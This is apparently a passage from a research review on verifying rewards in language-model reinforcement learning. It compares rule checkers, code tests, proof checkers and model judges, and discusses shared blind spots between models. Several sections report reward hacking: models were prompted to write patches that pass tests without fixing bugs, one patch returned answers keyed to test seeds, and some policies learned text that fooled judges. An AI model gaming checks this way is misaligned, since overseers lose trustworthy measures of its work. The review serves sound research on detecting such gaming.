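One reason may be that many of the checkers solve the problem themselves. The grid checker computes the minimum cost and compares it with the response, so it should give the same rewards as an answer that Claude computed with code. He and colleagues' judging criteria allow this, because a task can pass if a computer solves it easily. Their keywords include many topics where the natural task is to find an optimum, such as knapsack problems, edit distance and minimum spanning trees. For others, such as graph coloring and topological sorting, a checker can test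 the response against simple conditions. He and colleagues don't separate the results for these two groups. Doing so would have better tested checking that is easier than solving.

The problems were also small enough for a 7-billion-parameter model to solve in text. On small problems, a program can often find the answer by trying every possibility, even when no fast method exists. Checking instead of solving should matter more when neither the author model nor any program it could write can find a solution. The ReSyn comparison is therefore consistent with the generator-verifier gap. It shows that Claude's code was a much better source of rewards than its reasoning, at least on tasks like those in BBH. That advantage may be smaller with newer author models, which are better at long reasoning than Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2.

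The experiment doesn't test shared misconceptions either. The author was a Claude model and the policy was a Qwen model, so the policy may not have shared many of the author's misreadings. Misreading a rule usually has little effect on a policy that doesn't share the misreading. Models from different families share some mistakes, so ReSyn may have reinforced a few of them, but this wouldn't show in its benchmark averages. A more direct test would repeat the comparison with a Qwen model as author and look separately at questions where both models tend to misread the rule.

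The final filter may make shared errors more common among the checkers that remain. Suppose Claude writes the weekday checker from the earlier example and mistakenly leaves out both end dates. If it makes the same mistake when solving the problems, its answers pass unless it loses count, which is more likely over longer periods. Its success rate is then high for short periods and lower for longer ones, so the filter keeps the environment. If Claude includes the end dates when solving the problems, it fails at nearly every difficulty level, and the filter removes the environment.

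As in DeepSeek's pipeline, a misreading tends to survive if the model makes it both times. Claude's earlier review of the questions has the same weakness, because a model that misses the other reading will treat the question as clear. This is an inference from how the pipeline works, since He and colleagues did not compare the errors in the environments they kept with those in the ones they discarded.

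## Error rates of executable checkers and of model judges

Another way to compare executable checkers with model judges is to count their wrong verdicts. Gupta and Joshi compared such counts from studies published up to September 2026. They concluded that whether a check is too strict or too lenient depends on what it tests and who built it, so programs are not always too strict, nor language models always too lenient. They also warn that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of responses, whereas a policy's responses change during training.

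### Answers to mathematics problems

In mathematics, the usual executable checker is a rule checker, which extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with the stored answer using hand-written rules.

Cai and colleagues counted the errors of a rule checker and a model judge on the 500 problems of MATH-500, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy. The rule checker rejected 52 correct answers (10.4 percent of all 500 problems) and accepted no wrong ones. The model judge rejected 81 correct answers (16.2 percent of all problems) and accepted 168 wrong ones (33.6 percent).

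These percentages make the judge look better than it was, because a true false positive rate counts only the wrong responses. If c of the 500 responses were correct, the judge's Youden index would be

$$J = 1 - \frac{168}{500-c} - \frac{81}{c}$$

If 250 responses were correct, the judge would have accepted 67 percent of the wrong answers and 68 percent of the correct ones. No value of c gives a J above 0.04, so this judge hardly distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. The rule checker would have a J of about 0.79 under the same assumption.

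In one case, the problem was to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. The policy copied the signs wrongly and finished with a row of empty answer boxes, but the judge accepted the response. In a typical error of the opposite kind, the rule checker rejected the correct answer 0.028672 because the stored answer was the equivalent fraction 448/15625.

Cai and colleagues also trained policies with each kind of reward. The judge alone gave worse results than the rule checker, but having a judge recheck the answers that the rule checker rejected helped a little. The judge was a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. They observed these errors during reinforcement learning, so the policy may have learned to write some of the responses that the judge wrongly accepted.

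In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that judges were much less lenient. They first tested three widely used rule checkers on problems from four training datasets. GPT-4o decided whether each response matched the stored answer, and its decisions agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 1,000. More than 99 percent of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected about 14 percent of correct answers on average and 22 percent on one of the harder datasets.

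Several model judges then graded only the responses that a rule checker had not accepted. Qwen2.5-7B was too strict on ordinary responses. It accepted between 34 and 68 percent of the correct ones, depending on the dataset, and its precision implies that it accepted only about 1 to 4 percent of the wrong ones.

A judge that is more accurate on fixed responses can produce a worse policy when used in training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge to make it more accurate on fixed responses, then used it during training to recheck answers that a rule checker had rejected. The policy found patterns that the judge wrongly accepted, and its rewards diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts. The policy's best average on six mathematics tests was 55.6 percent, compared with 57.3 percent when they used the judge without fine-tuning and 55.0 percent with the rule checker alone.

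### Why rules reject and judges accept

A rule checker accepts an answer only if its rules can establish that it equals the stored one, so it needs a rule for every way of writing a correct answer. Huang and colleagues give 3 hours and 180 minutes, and 0.5π and 90°, as examples of equivalent answers. The checker rarely accepts a wrong answer, because a change of format rarely turns a wrong answer into the correct one. Wrong rejections become more common as the policy gets stronger, because the hard problems that only strong models solve tend to have answers that are harder to compare.

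How often an executable checker rejects correct answers depends heavily on the checker. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers without changing their mathematical meaning, so every rejection was an error. Four widely used checkers, given the same rewritten answers, accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of them.

Rule-based checkers can also be too lenient. One hand-written numeric checker in Xin's audit allowed a fixed relative error, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. These false positives are systematic, so a policy that tends to miscount by one could earn rewards for wrong answers whenever the correct answer is that large.

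Unlike an executable checker, a model judge doesn't reject by default whatever it can't match. It reads the whole response, so its verdict can depend on the wording as well as the answer. Cai and colleagues cite experiments in which a stock opening about solving the problem step by step led judges to accept many wrong answers. Huang and colleagues found that even empty characters or garbled text could fool judges that write out their reasoning before the verdict, while judges that gave a verdict directly were more robust. A policy can add such text to any response, as with the keywords in the arithmetic experiments, so a judge that rarely errs on ordinary responses can still be a poor source of reward.

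All these mathematics audits treat the stored answer as right, so they would count a reward for matching a wrong key as a correct verdict. Their results favour the rule checker for comparing answers but provide no evidence about the quality of model-written keys.

### Tests that accept wrong patches

Code tests, such as MBPP's, often lack the inputs on which a wrong program would fail. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for this fault in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each task includes the project's own fix, called the gold patch.

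Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 try to write patches that would pass a task's tests without solving the problem. He then compared the results of running each passing patch and the gold patch. On 11 of 49 tasks (22.4 percent), the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the gold patch. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, this rate averaged 57.8 percent over three runs.

The first version of the paper reported 28.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. But on three of the 14 tasks behind that figure, the patches counted as wrong were identical or nearly identical to the gold patch. Even the corrected rate may be too high, since a patch can differ from the gold patch and still be acceptable. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report describes lowers the rates to 8.2 percent for the older attacker and 21.8 percent for the newer one.

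These rates measure what a model can find when it looks for loopholes and is given part of the gold patch. Patches that tests had already accepted as training data are a better indication of what happens in training. Rajan compared 873 such patches, from the data used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, with the gold patches. On inputs that the bug report describes, 19.4 percent behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed these cases and judged 6.9 percent of the 873 to be wrong fixes. Zhang's figures for MBPP imply a similar rate, with real bugs in roughly 7 percent of rewarded programs. In two other training sets, Rajan's estimates were 5.4 and 2.3 percent.

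Some of the wrong fixes were blatant, such as a patch that recognized the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a table. On two tasks, the tests covered only unrelated work that the developers had bundled with the fix, so a patch that ignored the bug report earned full reward.

In 15 harmless differences, the accepted patch followed the model-written bug report more closely than the gold patch did. The report and the gold patch were inconsistent about what the program should do in those tasks, so a policy that followed the report could have lost its reward if the tests had covered that behavior.

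The share of tasks with a loophole can be much higher than the share of accepted patches that are wrong. On the benchmark DeepSWE, Rajan found loopholes in 9 of 112 tasks (8 percent) but judged only 12 of 1,344 accepted patches from leading models to be wrong (0.9 percent). However, a policy that finds a loophole often enough during training to earn rewards from it could learn to use it more often.

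Tests can also reject correct solutions. Rajan cites an audit in which OpenAI found this problem in at least 59.4 percent of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks. OpenAI had selected tasks that models often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower.

### Model-written tests that refuse the correct patch

Rajan also had Claude Sonnet 4 write additional tests to catch the wrong patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the gold patch, 65 (61.9 percent) failed. He examined six of the faulty tests and found errors such as a wrong import path, a repeated argument, and an assertion that reversed the function's documented behaviour.

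A test that rejects the correct patch doesn't necessarily reward a misconception. For example, a test with a wrong import path fails every patch, so it rewards nothing, and anyone with a correct solution can find the fault by running the test once.

A misconception earns the reward only if the test accepts a wrong patch that the policy is likely to write. The reversed assertion could do this, because it rejects the correct patch and may accept one with the same reversal. The 61.9 percent figure includes faults of both kinds, so it can't be used to estimate how often model-written tests reward shared mistakes.

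Running a new test on the gold patch removes both kinds of fault, but only because the gold patch is a trusted solution. Pipelines like DeepSeek's, in which the same agent writes both the solution and the checker, lack this safeguard.

Rajan's experiment also lets us compare a model judge directly with execution. The judge decided whether a new test would catch a particular wrong patch. Execution could settle 61 of the judge's yes answers, and only 31 were right. Of the other 30 tests, 14 failed on the gold patch and 16 passed on both the gold patch and the wrong one. When Rajan discarded tests that failed on the gold patch before asking the judge, the judge was right in 26 of 42 cases.

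The first version of the paper relied on the judge and claimed that 9 of 11 tasks were repaired, and Gupta and Joshi repeat that figure in their survey. In the revised analysis of one run, the judge marked seven of eight tasks with real loopholes as repaired, but execution confirmed only one repair. Both methods tested whether the same loopholes were fixed, so this result is stronger evidence for executable checks than a comparison of error rates from different tasks.

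*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a much more favourable result for model-written checkers. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs that check counterexamples to statements in group theory, ring theory and number theory. One of the researchers, who had graduate-level training in these areas, independently judged 177 of the policy's outputs, of which the checkers had accepted 101 and rejected 76. The researchers traced none of the errors they found to a faulty checker.

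The audit found no such error among 101 accepted outputs, so the true share is probably below 3 percent. A human gave the reference verdicts, so the audit could have exposed a misconception that Gemini and the policy shared. But counterexamples are a favorable case for executable checkers, because a program can test a concrete object against stated conditions. The project also covers 3,485 theorems, so 177 outputs can have tested only a small part of its checkers.

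### Generated websites

A model that writes a whole environment can create tasks that no policy could complete. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* reports that only 48.6 percent of 6,842 tasks on 500 generated websites, such as shops and banks, were executable. A search program tried sequences of actions up to a maximum length and counted a task as executable if one of them satisfied its completion check. Some tasks failed because a link to the checkout led nowhere or a button didn't work.

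Checking tasks against fixed rules and repairing them raised the share of feasible tasks to only 53.2 percent. A longer process, in which GPT-4 agents looked for defects and the system repaired them, raised it to 94.8 percent. But that process stops when every task has a path that satisfies its completion check, and the researchers used the same criterion to measure success.

A feasible task can still have a wrong check. If the instruction asks for the cheapest flight but the check accepts any booking, the task counts as feasible because the reward can be reached. The experiment's human success rates are more informative than feasibility, because people follow the instruction instead of searching for whatever the check accepts. Human success rose from 36.9 percent on the raw websites to 91.4 percent after the repairs, so it is unlikely that many of the repaired checks reject correct work.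 Some checks could still be too lenient, since a person who books the cheapest flight also passes a check that accepts any flight.

Many faults appear only in training. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training with collective rewards, describes 305 fixes to 114 environment repositories during one run, although the developers had audited the environments beforehand. Some public programming environments leaked the answers. SWE-Gym, for example, left the original fix in the project's version history, where the policy could look it up. Others had broken tasks, including R2E-Gym problems with empty descriptions.

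Avalon-M1's developers looked for such faults in the policy's own attempts. This is a good way to notice a policy copying a fix from the version history, but it is probably less effective against shared misconceptions, because a response containing one can look like an ordinary solution.

### Formal proofs

Proof checkers are the strictest kind of executable checker. If Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, accepts a proof, then the proof almost certainly establishes the formal statement. The kernel can't check whether that statement means the same as the original problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examines five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in total.

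The programs produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a formal certificate that the statement was unprovable or trivially true. These counts are not error rates, because several variants contain the same problems and many warnings concern only possible faults.

Some faults come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A translator who uses natural numbers where the problem needs integers can change its meaning without any error message. Other statements contained contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. An earlier version of a problem in the benchmark CombiBench had a minimality condition that nothing could satisfy, so a trivial proof was enough.

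Faults can also make a problem impossible. One problem in ProverBench swaps two variables in the general solution of an equation, so the statement is false and no policy should be able to prove it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that such defects both raise and lower models' scores. In training, trivial statements would give easy rewards and false ones would give none.

A bad translation doesn't always produce a false positive. If the policy is given the formal statement and proves it, it has done what the task asked, even if the statement differs from the textbook problem. A shared misreading can cause a false positive when the policy has to translate the problem itself, or when it answers the original question and its answer is checked against a model-written specification.

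### Where the correct verdicts came from

An audit can reveal a shared misconception only if whoever supplies the correct verdicts doesn't have it. The audits differ in whether they meet this condition and in who wrote the check.

| Audit | Author of the check | Source of the correct verdict | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, rule checkers | People | Stored answers, compared by GPT-4o | Refuses correct answers |
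| Rajan, accepted training patches | Mostly people | Gold patches, reviewed by Claude models | Accepts incomplete fixes |
| Rajan, additional tests | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gold patches | Refuses the correct patch |
| *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | A human expert | None traced to a checker |
| *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* | A language model | A search for a path that satisfies the check | Impossible tasks |

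Executable checkers do better than model judges when someone has already defined what counts as correct and the program only has to apply that definition. The rule checkers had stored answers, Rajan's executions had gold patches, and the counterexample checkers had stated mathematical conditions. For the first two, there is also direct evidence that model judges did worse at the same task.

The advantage of executable checkers over model judges is much less certain when a model has to work out what the task means as well as write the check. Human-written checkers can lose the advantage too if they test a proxy, as with the tests that covered only unrelated work. A judge that reads the bug report could in principle detect that a patch ignores it, which those tests couldn't do.

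None of these audits compares false positives when the author and policy are related with those when they are unrelated, so they measure error but not how much of it is shared. In Rajan's study, Claude models attacked the tasks, wrote the additional tests and reviewed the patches, so a shared misconception could have gone unnoticed. Adding more model reviewers might not help much, because Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

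## Ways to make the checker independent of the policy

Researchers have proposed keeping a checker from repeating the policy's mistakes by comparing separate solutions, adding more checks, changing the author model or what it sees, training the checker, or using evidence that doesn't come from a language model. Most of these methods catch slips and broken programs. A misreading that the author model and the policy share is harder to catch, and few experiments have tested for it.

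### Keeping a key when two solutions agree

An agreement filter keeps an answer key only if separate solutions to a question give the same answer. In *Loong*, Huang, Rishabh and colleagues (2026) have an agent write a question and a program that answers it. They run the program, have a model solve the question by reasoning in words, and treat matching answers as probably correct. They acknowledge that the two solutions can agree on a wrong answer, but believe this happens too rarely to harm training. They don't measure how often this happens, and they leave reinforcement learning on the filtered questions to future work.

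In an invented example, a model solves 1,000 questions twice, once with a program and once by written reasoning, and a filter keeps only the questions where the two answers match. The model misreads 50 questions, in the same way both times. It also makes slips in 5 percent of its programs and 20 percent of its reasoned solutions, whether or not it misread the question, and slips never produce matching answers. Using the programs' answers as keys without filtering would give about 98 wrong keys. The filter keeps 760 questions, 38 of them with wrong keys, so the share of wrong keys falls from 9.8 to 5 percent. But all 38 wrong keys come from misreadings, compared with about half before filtering. The filter also discards about 180 questions that the program answered correctly.

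If the misreading affects only one solution, the filter can discard a correct answer. In the weekday question, the program might count 3 days while the reasoning gives the correct answer, 5. A filter that requires the two answers to match drops the question, which could have taught the policy the correct reading. A filter that takes the majority of three solutions could do worse, because it would accept 3 if two of the solutions gave that answer.

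The quality figures that Huang and colleagues report come from a model judge, DeepSeek-R1, not from this filter. It judged questions and programs written by GPT-4.1-mini. On physics, it approved 93.9 percent when GPT-4.1-mini imitated a few examples. When GPT-4.1-mini instead rewrote existing questions to make them more complex, DeepSeek-R1 rejected 29.8 percent, and another 14.0 percent of the programs didn't run. GPT-4.1-mini answered 92.0 percent of the imitated questions correctly but only 62.0 percent of the more complex ones. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to greater difficulty, but the answer keys apparently came from GPT-4.1-mini's own programs, so wrong keys could explain part of it.

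### Why more checks stop helping

A developer could also have a model check each key several times and keep only the keys that pass every check. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what this achieves if the checks share blind spots. He gives each wrong answer its own probability α of passing a check, much as Eckhardt and Lee gave each input its own difficulty. A wrong answer passes k checks with probability αᵏ. If a fraction p₀ of the candidates is correct and correct candidates always pass, the share of correct answers among those that survive is

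$$r_k = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + (1-p_0)\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha^k]}$$

Now suppose that a fraction b of the wrong answers passes every time, because the checking model always makes the same mistake. More checks remove the other wrong answers but never these, so the share of correct answers can't rise above a ceiling:

$$r_\infty = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + (1-p_0)\,b}$$

If half the candidates are correct and 10 percent of the wrong ones always pass, the ceiling is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 91 percent. To see how quickly checking approaches this ceiling, suppose there are 1,000 candidate keys and 500 are wrong. Of the wrong keys, 50 always pass and the other 450 pass each check with probability 0.3, so the average probability that a wrong key passes the first check is 0.37. The last column shows what a developer would expect if they saw that average and assumed it applied to every wrong key at every check.

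| Number of checks | Wrong keys left | Correct share of the kept keys | Expected correct share if checks were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| 2 | 91 | 84.7% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 62 | 88.9% | 95.2% |
| 5 | 51 | 90.7% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 50 | 90.9% | over 99.99% |

The last five checks remove one wrong key. The 50 keys in the blind spot make up 10 percent of the wrong keys at first, 27 percent after one check, and 98 percent after five. If the policy shares the blind spot, these keys are also the most likely to reward its mistakes.

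Extra checks can lower the quality of the kept answers if they also reject correct ones. In another of Han's calculations, a check accepts on average 67 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. The share of kept answers that are correct peaks at 78.7 percent after five checks and falls to 62.3 percent after twenty, because some wrong answers pass nearly every time but few correct ones do.

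Han tested his method only on simulated data. He shows that a developer can estimate the correlation between checks from two verdicts on each wrong answer, provided the wrong answers come from the model being checked. The ceiling is harder to estimate. With five verdicts per answer, a blind spot where wrong answers always pass looks nearly the same as one where they pass 97 percent of the time, although the first has a ceiling of 91 percent and the second has none. Both estimates also require knowing which answers are wrong.

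A model may miss some of its own errors even when it knows enough to catch them. Han cites an experiment by Tsui (2025) in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5 percent of their own errors but caught the same errors when these came from outside. Checking answers in a fresh session could remove this part of the blind spot, but it would not help with a rule that the model misunderstands in every session.

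A checker's errors can also be correlated across the policy's responses to one question. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), Xin notes that these responses tend to give the answer in the same form, so a rule checker that can't parse that form rejects all of them. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between errors within groups of eight, though some of this may reflect the difficulty of the question. Xin's conclusion that adding checkers doesn't address the problem seems too strong, since a second checker would fix the errors across the whole group, provided it can parse the form.

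### A checker from another family can still have a large blind spot

Han recommends switching to a different model family when checks are strongly correlated, but he doesn't measure how much this helps. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured the blind spots of real models in a cascade, where a cheap model answers and another model decides whether to accept the answer or pass the question to an expensive model. The cheap models were from the Qwen2.5 family and the checkers were from OpenAI. The checkers didn't see the correct answers, which were reserved for measuring errors.

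| Model that answered | Model that checked | Problems | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | GPT-4o-mini | School mathematics | 12% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | GPT-4o-mini | School mathematics | 55% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | GPT-4o-mini | Hard competition mathematics | 42% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | GPT-4.1 | Hard competition mathematics | 5% |

All of these pairs cross families, so using a checker from a different developer doesn't guarantee a small blind spot. Rajput and colleagues attribute the rise from 12 to 55 percent to stronger models making subtler errors. Another possible explanation is that exact matching failed to recognize some correct answers, which the checking model was right to accept. The 32-billion-parameter model was marked wrong on 67 of 300 school problems, which is surprisingly many for a model of that size.

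GPT-4.1 caught nearly all the errors on the hard problems, but it rejected 46 percent of answers when only 39 percent were wrong, which implies that it rejected about 15 percent of the correct answers. It would still be a much better source of reward than a model that accepts 42 percent of wrong answers, although Rajput and colleagues consider it too expensive for a cascade meant to save money.

They also conjecture that a checking model from the same family as the answering model would have a larger blind spot. They didn't test this, because none of their checking models was a Qwen model. The only same-family pairing was in a separate experiment, in which they fine-tuned small Qwen models on corrected answers to the questions that the checking model had rejected. Corrections from Qwen2.5-32B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all made the small models worse. Training on unusually hard examples in another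 model's style had broken the format of the small models' answers, so the result provides little evidence about shared mistakes.

The fine-tuning experiment shows that a checker's own statistics can be misleading. In one run, GPT-4o-mini's estimate of the error rate in the delivered answers stayed near 3 percent, while the true rate ranged from 14 to 32 percent.

Rajput and colleagues also simulated a panel of four checkers that rejected an answer if any of them objected. This reduced the final error rate from 25 to 14 percent, but the simulated checkers had independent blind spots. Real models share many blind spots, so a real panel would probably reduce errors less.

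### Changing the author or what it sees

No published experiment seems to have measured how much a policy gains when a different model family writes its keys or checkers. ReSyn paired a Claude author with a Qwen policy but had no same-family author for comparison. Measurements of shared errors suggest the gain would be smaller when both models are strong.

Writing tests from the specification before any code exists is an easier method, since it only requires a new session. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, this raised the share of faults caught from about 14 to 25 percent, averaged over five models. But it only removes the faulty program from the context of the model writing the tests, so a model that misreads a word like "between" in the specification will still write a test that expects the wrong answer.

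When a question contains an ambiguous word, rewriting the question should work better than isolating the answer key's author. If the question says to count both dates, the author and the policy are both less likely to misread it. However, someone has to notice the ambiguity first, and a model that sees only one reading won't notice it.

### Training the checker along with the policy

A developer can also train a model to become a better checker. Pan and colleagues did this for majority-vote training, where a policy that rewards its own most common answers can fall into the consensus trap. In their method, CoVerRL, one model both answers and checks:

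1. The model answers a question 32 times, and its most common answer becomes the provisional key.
2. The same model then checks up to eight of the responses that gave this answer. The question stays in training only if more than half of these checks accept.
3. To train the checking, the method rewards the model for accepting the most common answer and for rejecting the least common one, in equal numbers.
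4. When a check finds an error, the model tries to correct its response and earns a reward if the new answer matches the key.

The table compares CoVerRL with ordinary majority-vote training. The figures are averages over three mathematics tests and one science test. A final answer is the one the model gives after checking its first attempt and revising it if necessary.

| Model | Majority vote, first answer | CoVerRL, first answer | CoVerRL, final answer |
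|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 33.1% | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.0% | 33.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1% | 43.8% | 45.8% |

Qwen3-1.7B-Base also got better at checking. The share of wrong samples it filtered out rose from about 22 to nearly 50 percent, while it discarded only about 5 percent of correct ones. The share of correct keys in training rose from 75 to 88 percent. When Pan and colleagues stopped updating the checking skill, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 69.0 to 64.6 percent, about the level of ordinary majority voting, so the gain depends on learning to check and not just on adding a filter.

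But half of the wrong samples still pass, and the training may protect shared misconceptions. If most responses to the weekday question give 3 and only one gives 5, the method trains the model to accept 3 and may well train it to reject the response that gives 5. CoVerRL can correct a mistake when careful reading of the solution exposes it, but it gets no information from outside the model. Training the checker can also fail outright. When Pan and colleagues combined majority voting with an existing method that didn't balance the two kinds of examples, the Llama model learned to reject almost every answer, and its accuracy collapsed.

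Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, use outside information to train a checker. They show a model a reference solution alongside a flawed attempt, because a model can often find an error by comparison that it would miss on its own. They then train the model to give the same feedback without the reference. The trained checker reads each attempt, describes any error it finds, and lets the answering model try again for up to 20 rounds.

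With Qwen3-8B as both policy and checker, training the checker raised accuracy from 20.6 to 27.4 percent on hard mathematics problems and from 11.4 to 42.4 percent on hard science questions. A trained checker with only 4 billion parameters did almost as well on the mathematics problems (26.4 percent).

Wu and Raghunathan also used the trained checker in reinforcement learning. They started with a policy that had stopped improving under ordinary training and had it revise its answers using the checker's feedback. Accuracy on first attempts at the hard mathematics problems rose from 36.7 to 47.7 percent, even without a checker at test time. Continuing ordinary training for the same number of steps did not raise accuracy.

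The method makes good use of trusted solutions but does not replace them, because these results depend on correct references. The reward in that training came from the true answer, so the checker only gave advice. If the reference were a model-written key with a shared misreading, the comparison would make every correct attempt look flawed, and the checker would learn to object to correct solutions. Since the checker also comments on new problems, it could then spread the misreading beyond the original question.

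### How much outside evidence training needs

Information from outside the models can expose a misconception that they all share, and existing data is the easiest kind to get. When Huang and colleagues prepared medical questions for *Loong*, GPT-4.1 wrote programs to answer them. Of the 1,117 programs that ran without an error, only 916 gave the answer stored in the original dataset. Some of the other 18 percent may have failed because the stored answer was wrong or the text matching missed a correct answer, but a filter that only tested whether programs run would have accepted all 1,117. Existing data can expose such errors only for questions that resemble ones with known answers.

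A proof checker can check answers to new questions. Gupta and Joshi describe *JURY-RL* (2026), in which the policy's majority answer counts as correct only if a proof of it passes Lean. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, against 35.56 when trained with true answers, and the two other models also matched training with true answers. This is the strongest result for any remedy that needs no human labels. But a model first has to translate the question and answer into Lean, and Lean can't detect a misreading introduced in that translation. Only 84.5 percent of the answers that passed were correct.

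A checker that runs programs can help even if its verdicts are unreliable. Gupta and Joshi report in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a checker that used tools was right about only 25 to 39 percent of the answers it approved. Giving approved answers more weight in the majority vote still improved on ordinary voting for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the answers it rejected made results worse, probably because a checker this unreliable rejects too many correct answers.

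Human labels can correct a misreading directly if they cover the right questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) used true labels for 20 percent of the training problems. This prevented majority-vote training from collapsing when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. Similarly, in a simulation by Rajput and colleagues, checking a random 40 percent of items only reduced the final error rate from 25 to 22 percent, because most of the checks went to items the checker already judged correctly.

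Rajput and colleagues suggest auditing the answers about which the checker is least certain. That should find ordinary errors, but models can all give the same wrong answer with high confidence, so the audit should also include some questions on which they all agree.

Labeling a random sample is still useful for measuring the problem. If 5 percent of the kept keys are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of containing at least one of them. A label can also correct more rewards when problems share a checker than when each has a separate key. Once a person finds that the weekday checker leaves out the end dates, correcting one loop repairs the reward for every pair of dates.

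Using correct rewards for part of the training is more expensive. In the arithmetic experiments of *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues sometimes replaced the faulty checker with an exact one. Gupta and Joshi report that using the exact checker every ten steps turned plateaus into mere delays, but preventing collapse required using it every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the rewarded keyword. With 64 questions per step and 500 steps, using it every ten steps requires correct answers to 3,200 questions, and using it every second step requires 16,000. A program can easily supply these answers for arithmetic. If the questions need a human expert, having to answer 16,000 of them would remove much of the reason for having a model write the keys.

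Repairing the tests that a policy is likely to exploit usually takes less work. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task before training to find where the tests accepted wrong code. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false positives. This method also needs a trusted source, which for Zhang was the stricter tests.

### An experiment on model family

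None of these studies shows whether a checker does more harm when it was written by a model from the policy's own family. An experiment could test this by holding the number of wrong keys constant and varying only which model made the mistakes. A Qwen model and a Llama model of similar accuracy would both answer a set of questions that have trusted answers. Researchers would then build two sets of keys with equally many errors, one with Qwen's wrong answers and one with Llama's, and use the trusted answers everywhere else. They would train a Qwen policy and a Llama policy on each set.

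Training both policies on both sets matters because every model might be more prone to the mistakes in one set than to those in the other. Comparing the two same-family runs with the two cross-family runs cancels that difference. *Verification Mirage* (2026) uses similar reasoning without any training. It had models check one another's answers to questions about medical images, in 180 combinations of dataset, answering model and checking model. Its statistical model separates a checker's extra tendency to accept its own errors from its general leniency and from how persuasive each model's errors are. A term for errors from the same family could replace the one for a model's own errors.

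The choice of which questions have wrong keys also affects what the experiment measures. If both sets have wrong keys on the same questions, any difference comes from which wrong answer the key contains. If each author's errors are left on the questions where they occurred, the difference also reflects the tendency of related models to fail on the same questions. The second design is closer to real training, and the first would help explain its result.

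Researchers would mainly need to measure the share of rewarded responses that are wrong according to the trusted answers, at the start and end of training. They would also need to measure accuracy on held-out questions with trusted answers, including new questions that invite the same misreadings. A difference in the first measure should be easier to detect. In Kim and colleagues' regression on Hugging Face data, sharing both a developer and a base architecture was associated with about 14 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, compared with an average of 42 percent. If this carried over to training, same-family keys would reward roughly a third more wrong responses at the start.

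The difference in accuracy could be small. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, replacing 10 percent of the keys with the policy's own errors lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, and another family's errors would presumably lower it too. Detecting the difference would therefore require several random seeds or a higher share of wrong keys. Zhang's study is a useful example because Zhang set the criteria in advance, including those for repeating the experiment with two other model families.

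Gupta and Joshi describe no such experiment in their survey of 58 studies, and a search of recent preprints found none. Zhu and Kang came closest. A first version of the experiment could add wrong answers from another model family to Zhu and Kang's existing problems.
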